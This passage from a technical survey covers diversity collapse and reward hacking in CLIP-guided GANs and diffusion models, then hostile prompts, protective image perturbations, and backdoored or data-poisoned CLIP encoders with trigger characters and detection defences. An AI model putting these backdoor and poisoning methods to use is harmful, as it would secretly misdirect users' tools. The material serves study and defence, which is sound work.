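A small difference in intra-LPIPS can accompany a visible difference in the images. Liu and colleagues describe HyperGAN-CLIP as collapsing severely onto single examples, yet its average intra-LPIPS is only 3.5% below StyleGAN-NADA's. Intra-LPIPS also didn't match people's judgements of SVL, which scored higher than StyleGAN-NADA but received half as many votes for diversity. This may be because artefacts can raise intra-LPIPS.

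The choice of guide affected diversity more than the choice of method did. For Dog to Cat, intra-LPIPS ranged from 0.444 to 0.463 across the five methods with the usual CLIP, and from 0.433 to 0.467 across the eight guides with StyleGAN-NADA alone. For cats, replacing the usual CLIP with DFN5B-CLIP improved the FID about as much as AIR did, and for babies it improved the FID more. Combining AIR with DFN5B-CLIP improved the FID for cats further, to 45.6, but intra-LPIPS was no better than for StyleGAN-NADA with the same guide.

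### Why the earlier gains look smaller

Jeon and colleagues reported that SVL raised intra-LPIPS from 0.460 to 0.507 for Dog to Cat, a gain of 10%. They also found better recall with similar precision, which suggests more variety without a loss of realism. When Liu and colleagues re-tested the same adaptation, the gain was only 2.4%, from 0.4439 to 0.4547. SVL's FID scores were much closer, at 61.3 in the original paper and 65.8 in the re-test, so Liu and colleagues seem to have reproduced the quality of its cats fairly well.

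SVL's results depend heavily on its settings. When Jeon and colleagues made the penalty on changes to the generator's weights ten times weaker, the FID for cats rose from 61.3 to 77.9, and when they made it ten times stronger, the FID rose to 81.8. They tuned these settings on Dog to Cat, and used a weaker penalty for artistic styles such as sketches. Settings tuned for cats may work poorly for babies, which could explain part of SVL's FID of 158.8 on babies. This sensitivity may make the comparison unfair, and it is also a practical weakness, because a user with no photographs of the target could not use FID to tune the settings.

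The two tests of IPL measured different things. Guo and colleagues relied mainly on the Inception Score and a user study, and did not report FID or intra-LPIPS. The user study also counted how well each image preserved its source, so IPL's tendency to adapt too little may have helped it there. That tendency would not help with FID, which compares the results only with real target images.

Five targets appear in both papers: Pixar characters, werewolves, wall paintings, Ukiyo-e and cartoons. In the earlier paper, IPL had a higher Inception Score than StyleGAN-NADA on all five, by 35% for Ukiyo-e. In the later paper, IPL's intra-LPIPS was higher than StyleGAN-NADA's on four of them, by at most 2.4%, and 6% lower on Pixar characters. So the later test supports some gain in diversity from IPL, but a much smaller one than the Inception Score suggests.

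The papers disagree more directly about how well IPL captures the target style. Guo and colleagues compared the generated images with three reference pictures per target and found IPL closer than StyleGAN-NADA in most cases. Liu and colleagues collected their own reference pictures and measured the distance in CLIP's space. On the five shared targets, IPL was closer on two and further away on three. Such small reference sets can easily favour one method by chance.

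AIR's results need similar caution, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings using the same two tasks for which they report FID. Modest changes to those settings moved the FID by up to about ten points. For example, saving anchors at intervals of 15% of the run instead of 10% improved the FID for babies from 62.1 to 58.9 but worsened it for cats from 56.2 to 61.9. AIR's advantage over StyleGAN-NADA for babies is only 6.2 points. Still, all eight weights that Liu and colleagues tried for the added loss gave a better FID than StyleGAN-NADA on both tasks.

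### Following CLIP's curved geometry

AIR shortens the text offsets but still compares them with image offsets using ordinary cosine similarity. Oh et al. (2024) changed this comparison in *On mitigating stability-plasticity dilemma in CLIP-guided image morphing via geodesic distillation loss*. They argue that following a straight text offset can move an image's embedding off the curved region where real images lie, so that some edits distort the picture and others hardly change it.

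A geodesic is the shortest path between two points in a curved space. Here the "points" are whole subspaces of CLIP's space. Principal component analysis reduces each of the two sets of features, image and text, to a subspace of 256 dimensions. The method then rotates one subspace into the other along the shortest path and averages over all the subspaces on the way:

Q = ∫₀¹ Π(ν) Π(ν)ᵀ dν

The columns of Π(ν) are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace a fraction ν of the way along the path. Q is a 512-by-512 matrix that gives the most weight to directions the two subspaces share. The new loss uses it to compare the offsets:

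L_inter = 1 − ( ΔIᵀ Q ΔT ) / ( ‖Q^½ ΔI‖ ‖Q^½ ΔT‖ )

If Q were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary directional loss. A second loss of the same form compares the embeddings of the image at consecutive training steps, which discourages sudden jumps. A third loss, the LPIPS distance with a weight of 0.3, keeps the image visually close to the original.

Oh and colleagues tested the combination in StyleGAN-NADA with its default settings. Under the directional loss, faces adapted to "hulk" hardly changed except for a green tint on the teeth, while faces adapted to "Pixar" and "Cubism" changed so much that they no longer resembled the original person. The new loss gave more convincing results for both kinds of target. They also measured the embeddings of 100 images per prompt throughout training. At every stage, the new loss moved them further from the source images and closer to the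 target.

The number of dimensions controlled how much the images changed. With 64 or 128, the images didn't reflect the text properly, and with all 512 they changed too drastically. Oh and colleagues chose 256 as a compromise, based on example pictures.

A test without a generator showed more clearly that preserving the source can weaken the requested style. The test used CLIP to change images from 16 ImageNet categories to match prompts such as "A pencil drawing of a [category] on canvas". The directional loss often failed to preserve the object, including the round shape of a ping-pong ball. The new loss preserved it, and its images had higher CLIP scores for the category name, but the directional loss scored higher for the requested style.

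It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the curved geometry. The images had distinct artefacts with the L_inter loss alone and were much less realistic without the LPIPS term. The LPIPS term is an ordinary limit on visible change that could also be added to the directional loss, but Oh and colleagues did not report that combination or any measure of variety. The greater distance from the source images could make collapse more likely, although the LPIPS term should oppose this by tying each new image to its own source. Liu and colleagues left the geodesic loss out of their comparison, so nobody has yet measured it against AIR.

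## Do diffusion models guided or trained by CLIP fail in the same way?

Diffusion models can fail in both of the ways that GANs do, depending on whether CLIP is used in sampling or training. When CLIP guides the sampling of a frozen model, the main risk is an image that scores higher with CLIP than with people. When CLIP, or a model built from it, supplies the reward for training, the images can also become nearly identical. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found this collapse in models such as Stable Diffusion 3.

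### Guiding each denoising step

At every denoising step, CLIP guidance shifts the diffusion model's prediction along the gradient of the CLIP score. The difficulty is that CLIP has to score an image that is still noisy. The image at step t is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · w

where x₀ is a clean image, w is random noise, and α_t runs from almost 0 at the start of sampling to almost 1 at the end. When α_t is 0.1, the noise has a weight of 0.95 and the picture only 0.32. CLIP's training pictures looked nothing like this, so its gradient is unreliable.

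One solution is to train CLIP on noisy images. Nichol and colleagues did this for *GLIDE* in 2021, using the same noise levels as their generator and telling the image encoder which step each image came from. Another is to show CLIP an estimate of the finished picture, as CLIP-JEM's guidance does:

x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε(x_t) ) / √α_t

Here ε(x_t) is the noise that the diffusion model predicts. The public CLIP can score the resulting estimate of the clean image without retraining. But early in sampling, the noisy image x_t could still turn into many different pictures, and the estimate is roughly their average, so CLIP scores a blurry image.

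Programs that guided diffusion with the public CLIP usually needed augmentations and extra losses to produce recognisable pictures. Nichol and colleagues guided diffusion with a CLIP trained on noised images, without augmentations or extra losses, and judged the results as good as or better than those of one popular program. The two systems also used different diffusion models, so training CLIP on noised images may not explain the whole difference.

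### Human ratings and CLIP scores disagree

Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance at varying strengths. Classifier-free guidance was better or nearly as good at every balance between precision and recall, and between FID and Inception Score. CLIP guidance did better when they plotted CLIP score against FID, because it could raise the CLIP score much further.

"GLIDE: Towards Photorealistic Image Generation and Editing with Text-Guided Diffusion Models" hypothesizes that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation, the public ViT-B/16. A different CLIP model, larger and trained on noised images, had guided the generation. If the hypothesis is right, adversarial examples transferred from one CLIP model to another.

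Human ratings supported this suspicion, since people preferred classifier-free guidance both for realism and for matching the caption. But the Elo ratings also imply that people would choose a CLIP-guided image over an unguided one about 69% of the time for matching the caption, though only 52% for realism. Part of the higher CLIP score therefore reflected a real improvement. The ratings can't show whether the rest came from hidden pixel patterns or from visible features that CLIP overvalues.

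CLIP guidance can't teach a diffusion model to repeat itself, because the weights stay fixed and every image starts from its own noise. Strong guidance still reduces variety. As Nichol and colleagues increased the guidance, precision rose at the expense of recall. In the ideal case, guidance of strength γ draws images with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp( γ s(x, c) )

where p is the original model's distribution and s(x, c) the score of image x with caption c. Raising γ concentrates the probability on a smaller set of high-scoring images.

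### Fine-tuning with the directional loss

In *DiffusionCLIP*, Kim and colleagues changed the diffusion model's weights instead, much as StyleGAN-NADA changes those of a GAN. The training loop has three stages:

1. Turn a photograph into noise with a deterministic version of the diffusion process. Kim and colleagues go between 300 and 600 steps into a 1,000-step process, but cover the distance in 40 jumps.
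2. Remove the noise with the copy of the model that is in training, in only 6 jumps.
3. Compare the result with the photograph, pass the gradient of the loss back through all 6 jumps, and update the weights.

The original model can recover each photograph almost perfectly from its noise image, so the noise image retains the photograph's details. Training takes one to seven minutes per target text.

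The loss combines the directional CLIP loss with an identity loss, which penalises differences in pixels and, for faces, in the output of a face-recognition network. Kim and colleagues credit the directional loss with preventing collapse, but the identity loss probably helps too, because one repeated picture can't closely resemble many different photographs. Unlike the directional loss, the identity loss doesn't weaken as the images move away from their sources. However, it is least suitable for edits that call for large changes in shape and colour, such as artistic styles and changes of species, and the directional loss also protects least against collapse in those edits.

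Because passing gradients through several denoising steps is slow, *Towards Real-time Text-driven Image Manipulation with Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2023) computes the directional loss on a single-step estimate of the clean image. This estimate lacks fine detail, but the trained model restores it with a few ordinary denoising steps when editing a photograph.

In *AIR*, Liu and colleagues tested their refined text directions on diffusion models as well as on StyleGAN. They adapted one model of faces and one of dogs to 14 targets in total:

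| Measure | StyleGAN-NADA's method | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Average intra-LPIPS (higher is more varied) | 0.5164 | 0.5207 |
| Average distance from target examples in CLIP's space | 0.2797 | 0.2513 |
| FID, Human to Baby | 63.68 | 58.74 |
| FID, Dog to Cat | 84.75 | 77.15 |

AIR came closer to the target examples in all 14 cases, but its images were only 0.8% more diverse on average, and less diverse in four cases. As with StyleGAN, better text directions improved the images' match to the target far more than their variety.

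The type of generator made a larger difference. On the same 14 adaptations, StyleGAN-NADA's method had an average intra-LPIPS of about 0.44 with StyleGAN, so the diffusion models scored roughly 17% higher. Their images may already have been more varied before the adaptation. They also weren't consistently more realistic, since the FID for cats was worse with diffusion (84.75) than with StyleGAN (70.87).

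### CLIP as a reward

Most recent work bases a reward on CLIP. As Hong, Kao and colleagues explain in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models trained further to predict which of two images people prefer. The Aesthetic Score comes from a small network that reads CLIP's image embeddings. Other rewards don't involve CLIP. For example, an object detector can check whether an image contains three giraffes, and text-recognition software can check the spelling on a sign.

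Some training methods, such as DRaFT and ReFL, pass the reward's gradient through the image into the generator, as StyleGAN-NADA does. Others, such as Flow-GRPO, use only the value of the reward. Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and computes an advantage for each image:

A_i = ( R_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because this method can only reinforce images the model produces, some researchers expect it to find fewer adversarial solutions. But small accidental changes can still accumulate over thousands of updates.

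Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where the reward rises while the images get worse. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse. Semantic collapse corresponds closely to adversarial solutions in CLIP-guided GANs, and diversity collapse to mode collapse in those models.

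### Why the reward alone favours one image

If training maximises only the average reward, the best possible generator produces the highest-scoring image every time, for the same reason that the global CLIP loss favours a single image. In a text-to-image model, each prompt has its own highest-scoring image, so the model can still make different pictures for "cat" and "boat" while producing the same cat from every random seed.

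Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, show how training approaches this point. In each round, the model generates images, gives each a weight w(x) that rises with its reward, and learns from the weighted set. If it learns perfectly in every round, its distribution after N rounds is

q_N(x) = w(x)^N · q(x) / Z_N

where q is the original distribution and Z_N makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one image has a weight 10% higher than another and both start out equally likely. After 100 rounds, it is almost 14,000 times as likely. As N grows, all the probability moves to the image with the highest reward.

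The usual remedy is a penalty on moving away from the original model π₀. Training then maximises

E[ R(x) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where KL measures how far the new distribution π has moved from the old one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is now

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( R(x) / β ) / Z

To check this, we can write the objective in terms of π* as β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term doesn't depend on π. KL is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

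This is the same formula as for ideal CLIP guidance, with 1/β in place of γ. An image that the original model would never make keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, which rules out most images that look like static. But a small β still allows variety to nearly collapse. If two images start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.05 higher, it becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other with β = 0.1 and 148 times as likely with β = 0.01.

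According to *MEND* (2026), methods such as Flow-GRPO target this distribution when they include the penalty. DRaFT and ReFL instead move every sample along the reward's gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Their basic versions therefore have no fixed target that would preserve variety.

### Experiments with CLIP-based rewards

Fan and colleagues provide the most direct test of CLIP. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with a CLIP reward, using their own method and two others, RAFT and ReFT. Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models that learns a velocity for moving from noise to an image. Without a penalty, all three methods produced nearly identical images of a cat in the sky. When Fan and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the new and original velocities, which limits how far the new model's distribution of images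 can be from the original's, the images varied again with all three methods. The evidence is sample pictures, so it doesn't show how much variety the penalty recovered.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, a different team from the one behind *AIR*, found the same failure with PickScore. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty:

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic Score | DeQA (image quality) |
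|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 |
| Trained without penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 |
| Trained with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 |

Without the penalty, the images converged on one style, and different seeds gave almost the same picture. The table doesn't show this because every measure scores images one at a time. The penalty preserved variety in the examples and lowered PickScore by only 0.10 points, but training took longer.

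The drop in score can be larger. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026), a similar experiment with the FLUX model generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The KL penalty increased diversity but reduced PickScore from 0.243 to 0.233, or one point on the scale of the table above. Some researchers stop training early instead. For its comparison of FLUX models trained on PickScore alone, *Multi-GRPO* (2025) took all its example pictures from an early checkpoint to limit reward hacking.

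Passing the reward's gradient into the generator can cause both failures at once. When *VARD* (2025) trained a model on HPSv2 this way, the images became unrealistic and similar to one another. Methods with a KL penalty did better.

Hong and colleagues used HPSv2 as a reward to train Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion. The images became oversaturated, and the evaluation scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible flaws, such as duplicated limbs. HPSv2 scored the better image higher in 53% of pairs, and the Aesthetic Score did so in 42%, compared with 50% for guessing. These rewards therefore barely penalized such flaws.

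A higher PickScore also doesn't imply a higher CLIP score. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists a CLIP score of 27.99 for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 27.81 after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore with the penalty.

### Experiments with other rewards

Rewards unrelated to CLIP also lead to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the KL penalty, but the DeQA quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. A reward for correct spelling caused a smaller drop, to 3.66, which the penalty again prevented. The visible damage with these rewards was mainly to quality, whereas with PickScore it was to variety.

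Variety fell too when another team measured it. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Their diversity measure is the average distance between images of the same prompt in DINOv3's embedding space:

| Training | GenEval accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 21.84 |
| Reward only | 0.95 | 15.60 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 0.81 | 21.73 |
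| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 |

Since the detector has no connection with CLIP, the loss of variety can't be due to CLIP's embedding space. It fits the argument that any fixed reward for single images favours repetition.

The ordinary KL penalty saved the variety but slowed learning. GARDO tries to avoid this trade-off with three changes:

- **A selective penalty.** GARDO compares each image's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models. It penalises only the roughly 10% of images whose training reward looks most suspiciously high.
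- **A moving reference.** From time to time, the current model replaces the original as the reference for the penalty.
- **A diversity term.** If an image has a positive advantage, GARDO multiplies the advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. Bad images gain nothing from being unusual.

In theory, the moving reference could reduce variety. If training reached the optimum π* before each replacement, every round would multiply the distribution by exp(R/β) again, and according to Fan and colleagues, this repeated weighting ends in a single image. The table is consistent with this concern, since GARDO without its diversity term was less varied than the model with an ordinary penalty. The diversity term more than made up the difference, but it uses the same DINOv3 embeddings as the diversity measure, so other measures might show a smaller gain.

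### Rewarding variety and combining rewards

A diversity reward addresses the cause of collapse more directly than a KL penalty does, because it makes each image's reward depend on the other images in its group. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) spreads such a reward over the denoising steps. The reward for each step is the change in the group's diversity, D(after) − D(before). When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends on the diversity of the finished images. According to the paper, a model may exploit this bonus too, and do worse on the main task as a result.

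*DiverseGRPO* (2025) used its own diversity reward to raise variety by up to 18.8% over Flow-GRPO on DreamSim, a measure of perceptual difference. For a prompt asking for a cute young woman, the Flow-GRPO model repeated almost the same expression and viewpoint. But the comparison left out Flow-GRPO's KL penalty because the penalty slows improvement, so it doesn't show whether a diversity reward works better than the penalty.

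Combining several rewards is less promising as a defence against collapse. A weighted sum of single-image rewards still scores each image on its own, so some image has the highest total and the model can collapse to it. Combining rewards can still make that image better. Hong and colleagues found that adding an object detector to HPS made training more stable but did not remove the oversaturated colours and distorted objects.

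Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image contains unrealistic flaws. It scored the better image higher in 80% of their test pairs. For the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone had lowered the realism score from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. The aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. They did not measure variety.

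*MEND* notes that few papers on training image generators with rewards report diversity, and those that do use different measures. In August 2026, *PAST* still described reward hacking in these models as unresolved.

### Optimising one image at a time

A reward can also be used at run time, with the generator's weights frozen. Reranking is the simplest example, and other methods adjust the noise or the intermediate images to raise the reward. As with CLIP guidance, this can't train the model to produce repetitive images.

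Results with FLUX fit this expectation. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) optimised 1,125 images for the Aesthetic Score and compared them with unoptimised images from the same starting noise. The Inception Score stayed within its normal variation, and the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, rose slightly.

Frozen weights don't prevent reward hacking within a single image. *MIRA* (2025) shows this with a deliberately crude reward for darkness, on prompts that each name an animal. With a weaker penalty for leaving the original model's distribution, the pictures became darker but their CLIP scores for the prompt fell. With a strong penalty, the animal remained but the pictures did not become dark enough.

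## What can a hostile prompt or image do?

A hostile prompt can make an image generator draw the wrong thing, and a doctored photograph can spoil an edit. A tampered copy of CLIP can do similar damage whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. These failures need an attacker, unlike the adversarial solutions that an optimiser finds by itself. The attacker may not be the person who wants the picture. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) points out that people use online tools to improve their prompts, and that a malicious tool could secretly alter them.

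The effect of a hostile prompt or image depends on whether CLIP's gradient shapes the picture or CLIP only encodes the prompt, as in Stable Diffusion. Researchers have tested hostile prompts mostly on systems that use CLIP as an encoder.

### A few added characters

Five added characters can be enough to change what Stable Diffusion draws. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, searched for an altered prompt t′ that minimises

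cos( g(t), g(t′) )

where t is the original prompt and g is CLIP's text encoder. The search never runs the image model, so an attacker needs only the text encoder, which is public. An earlier attack on text-to-image models had needed 10,000 queries for each altered prompt.

Zhuang and colleagues tested 20 prompts with 10 images each. For the untargeted attack, where any change to the picture counted as success, they measured the CLIP score between the images and the original prompt. For the targeted attack, which aimed to remove one object, they measured the score between the images and that object's name.

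| Attack | No added characters | Random characters | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.203 |
| Targeted | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.186 |

Random characters made little difference, so the damage depended on which characters were added. In one untargeted example, the added characters lowered the score for "A black bicycle against a brick wall" from 0.293 to 0.217. Some of the pictures resembled the robot from the film *WALL-E*, possibly because the model had combined "wall" with an "E" among the added characters. But adding "WALLE" to the prompt left the score at 0.291, and changing "wall" to "wall-E" only lowered it to 0.285.

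For the targeted attack, Zhuang and colleagues compared the embeddings of sentences with and without the object to find which numbers in the embedding changed most consistently when the object was mentioned. They then limited the search to those numbers. In the example pictures, the bicycle disappeared and the brick wall stayed. The scores measure only the loss of the object, so these pictures are the only evidence that the rest of the scene survived.

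A changed prompt can produce a different picture without the model making a mistake. Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs*, found that changing one character can turn a word into another word, and the generator then correctly draws a different object. For example, the picture should change if "shop sign" becomes "stop sign". They therefore excluded changes that create new English words. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image* (2023) instead tried to preserve the meaning by using only errors that people make, such as typos and phonetic misspellings.

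### Do these attacks work on CLIP guidance?

No one seems to have published a test of hostile prompts on a system that follows CLIP's gradient, such as VQGAN+CLIP or StyleGAN-NADA. In principle, the attacks should carry over. In Crowson and colleagues' method, for example, the optimiser's target is the prompt's embedding, so if an attacker moves the embedding, the optimiser works towards the wrong picture.

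Image-side defences would not help against a hostile prompt. Augmentation alters copies of the image but not the prompt. Ganz and Elad froze the text encoder when they trained CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM, so a hostile prompt would move the target just as far as in the original CLIP models.

Image search is the best indirect evidence, because it ranks photographs by the same CLIP score that guidance tries to raise. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) altered 1,000 MS COCO captions to bring their embeddings closer to that of an unrelated text. A large CLIP model ranked the right photograph first 49.1% of the time with the original captions, 37.3% with one character changed and 30.7% with two. A hostile prompt can therefore change which picture scores highest, although an optimiser creates a new picture instead of choosing from existing photographs.

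The directional CLIP loss may be especially sensitive to hostile prompts because it depends on the difference between two text embeddings. In another test by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, changing one character in a caption reduced its cosine similarity with the original to 0.56 on average. That corresponds to a distance of 0.94, almost as large as the distance Liang and colleagues measured between unrelated texts, though the CLIP models may differ. If the source and target texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an invented figure), their embeddings would be only 0.45 apart, so an error of 0.94 in the target embedding would affect the direction between them more than the intended change does.

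The results for Stable Diffusion may not transfer exactly to CLIP-guided generation. Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token in the prompt, whereas the CLIP score uses one embedding for the whole text, so the same added characters could affect the two systems differently. A frozen generator also limits the damage, since a StyleGAN trained on faces can't generate a robot whatever the prompt is.

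### Making the text encoder more robust

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained CLIP's text encoder to resist small changes to a prompt. Their method, LEAF, minimises

min_θ Σ_t max_{t′} ‖ g(t) − g_θ(t′) ‖²

Here g is the original text encoder, which stays fixed, and g_θ is the copy being trained. The inner maximization finds t′, the most harmful version of caption t with one character changed. Training then moves the copy's embedding of t′ towards the original encoder's embedding of t. Because the copy's embeddings stay close to the original ones, the copy can replace the text encoder in Stable Diffusion without retraining the image model.

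Testing every possible change would take too long, so LEAF tries 50 random positions in the caption, keeps the most vulnerable one, and then tries 50 random characters there. This takes about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, while two versions of an earlier method take 15 to 118 seconds. LEAF gives nearly the same robustness. Training used 80,000 captions and ran on a single graphics card.

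LEAF also excludes changes that create new English words. Without this rule, training would push the encoder to give "bear" and "beer" the same embedding. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped the rule, the embeddings of different category names moved closer together, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, accuracy was 72.6%.

They then put the robust encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger version that uses two CLIP text encoders. The table gives the CLIP score (× 100) between the images and the original MS COCO captions, as measured by another CLIP model:

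| Changed characters | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, robust encoder | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, robust encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

The attack searched for new changes to the prompt against each encoder, which is a fairer test than reusing prompts that had fooled the original encoder. When the attack changed two characters, the robust encoders reduced the drop in score by about a third in both systems. On clean prompts, they lowered the score by half a point for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a tenth of a point for SDXL.

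The benefit was smallest for a single changed character. On captions from Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 30.37 with the robust encoder and 30.72 with the original one. Yet the robust encoder kept the altered captions much closer to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 instead of 0.63. One possible explanation is that keeping the embedding of the whole text stable doesn't fully stabilise the separate vectors that Stable Diffusion uses.

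LEAF does not cover attacks that replace whole words or alter text and images together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues paired their text encoder with a robust image encoder, and the pair resisted changes to either input in classification tests, but they did not use the pair to guide a generator. In CLIP guidance, a robust text encoder would only make the target more stable, and the optimiser could still find an image that fools the image encoder. There seem to be no published image-generation results for any other robust CLIP text encoder from 2025 or 2026.

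### Altered source photographs

Most research on altered source photographs treats the alteration as protection. The owner of a photograph adds faint changes that act as a hostile input to an editing system, so that other people can't use the photograph to make a deepfake.

Shim and Yoon (2023), in *LEAT*, tested this on StyleCLIP. Before StyleCLIP can edit a photograph, an encoder E has to turn it into a latent code. The attack looks for a small change η to the photograph x that moves this code as far as possible:

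max_η L( E(x), E(x + η) )

where L measures the difference between the two codes. The text of the edit plays no part in this step, so one alteration can disrupt edits that the owner never anticipated. In a test with 500 faces and edits that the attack had not used, it disrupted 98.4% of the results. An older approach, which tries to distort the finished images for a few known edits, disrupted 94.8%.

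A result counted as disrupted if it differed enough from the normal edit on any one of three measures (pixel values, facial identity or perceptual distance). These figures therefore don't mean that nearly all the edited pictures were unusable.

Shim and Yoon designed each alteration to work on four deepfake systems at once, one of which was StyleCLIP. When they averaged the gradients from the four systems, one system dominated and the attack disrupted only 0.6% of StyleCLIP's edits. Scaling each gradient to the same length solved this. Even so, a single alteration disrupted all four systems for only 56.2% of the photographs.

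The attack on StyleCLIP corrupts the latent code before CLIP guides the edit. It doesn't involve CLIP, so a robust CLIP would not prevent the damage.

An attacker might also target CLIP's image encoder, but there seems to be no published test of this in CLIP-guided editing. *TextCLIP* (2023), which describes a CLIP-guided face editor, acknowledges that "CLIP is at risk of being attacked" but doesn't elaborate. Kim and colleagues' argument that the directional loss resists adversarial attacks applies to a generator that has to fool CLIP on many images. The loss offers little protection against someone who can compute a perturbation to spoil the editing of one photograph.

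Such an attack could interfere with the directional loss through the source image. Freiberger and colleagues found that a small change to a picture can move its embedding a long way. If an editor started from a picture altered in this way, the image offset would be measured from a misleading point. Removing the alteration could change the embedding more than the requested edit does.

Results are mixed for diffusion editors that use CLIP only to encode the prompt. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that protective noise often failed to stop the edit and could even make the result match the prompt better. The proposed explanation is that the diffusion model replaces noisy areas with new content based on the prompt.

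Newer methods are designed to avoid this problem. Trippodo, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) disrupt the editor's connections between words and parts of the image. They don't know the future edit prompt, so they use an automatic caption of the photograph instead. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) adds the perturbation during a diffusion process instead of changing the pixels directly, and reports strong disruption of both GAN and diffusion editors.

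### Tampered copies of CLIP

An attacker can also tamper with CLIP itself and share the altered copy online. Struppek and colleagues trained a copy of the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 to give any prompt containing a certain trigger the embedding of a hidden text. Ordinary prompts were trained to keep their original embeddings. The trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "o" that looks the same as a Latin one. Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes.

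With ordinary prompts, the pictures changed only slightly and looked just as good. With the trigger, most of the example pictures showed the hidden text's content, although some prompts needed more than one trigger character to remove all traces of the original request. An encoder with 32 backdoors still worked, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly. A user who tried a few normal prompts would therefore be unlikely to notice anything wrong. Software could check prompts for non-Latin letters but would miss triggers such as acronyms.

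Struppek and colleagues also put the encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search system. They entered the same query 32 times, each time with a different trigger, and the system returned pictures close to the hidden texts. The search relies on matching embeddings, as CLIP guidance does, so the same encoder would probably misdirect guidance too, though nobody seems to have published a test of this.

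Attackers may not need access to the model. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added images with misleading captions to CLIP's training data, which an attacker could do by posting them on the web. Their attacks succeeded in up to 95.83% of cases when targeting particular images and up to 98.68% when using a trigger in the text. Three existing defences failed to stop them. The main tests covered classification and image search.

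Tampering also works on CLIP's image encoder. *BadEncoder* (2021) added a backdoor that made more than 99% of images with the trigger fall into the attacker's chosen category, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. These tests covered only classification. In CLIP guidance, if the prompt matched the attacker's category, the optimiser could exploit such a backdoor to raise the score by drawing the trigger instead of the object.

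*Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) tested image generation with a version of Stable Diffusion that makes variations of an input picture. The tampered model produced normal variations of ordinary pictures, but it produced cats when the input contained the trigger. This model doesn't follow CLIP's gradient, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a tampered CLIP guided the generation.

Defenders can detect a tampered image encoder by searching for a pattern that pushes many different images into the same category. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) used this approach to distinguish clean encoders from tampered ones and identify the attacker's target category when the trigger was noise, a triangle or written text. Defenders often lack access to the model's weights and gradients, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), but people who use CLIP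 guidance already have this access, so they could run such a search. Repairing a tampered encoder is harder. In tests on classifiers, *CLIP-Inspector* found that further training on clean images reduced the attack's success rate only from 84.4% to 64.6%.

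## How can a defence be judged when CLIP is also the judge?

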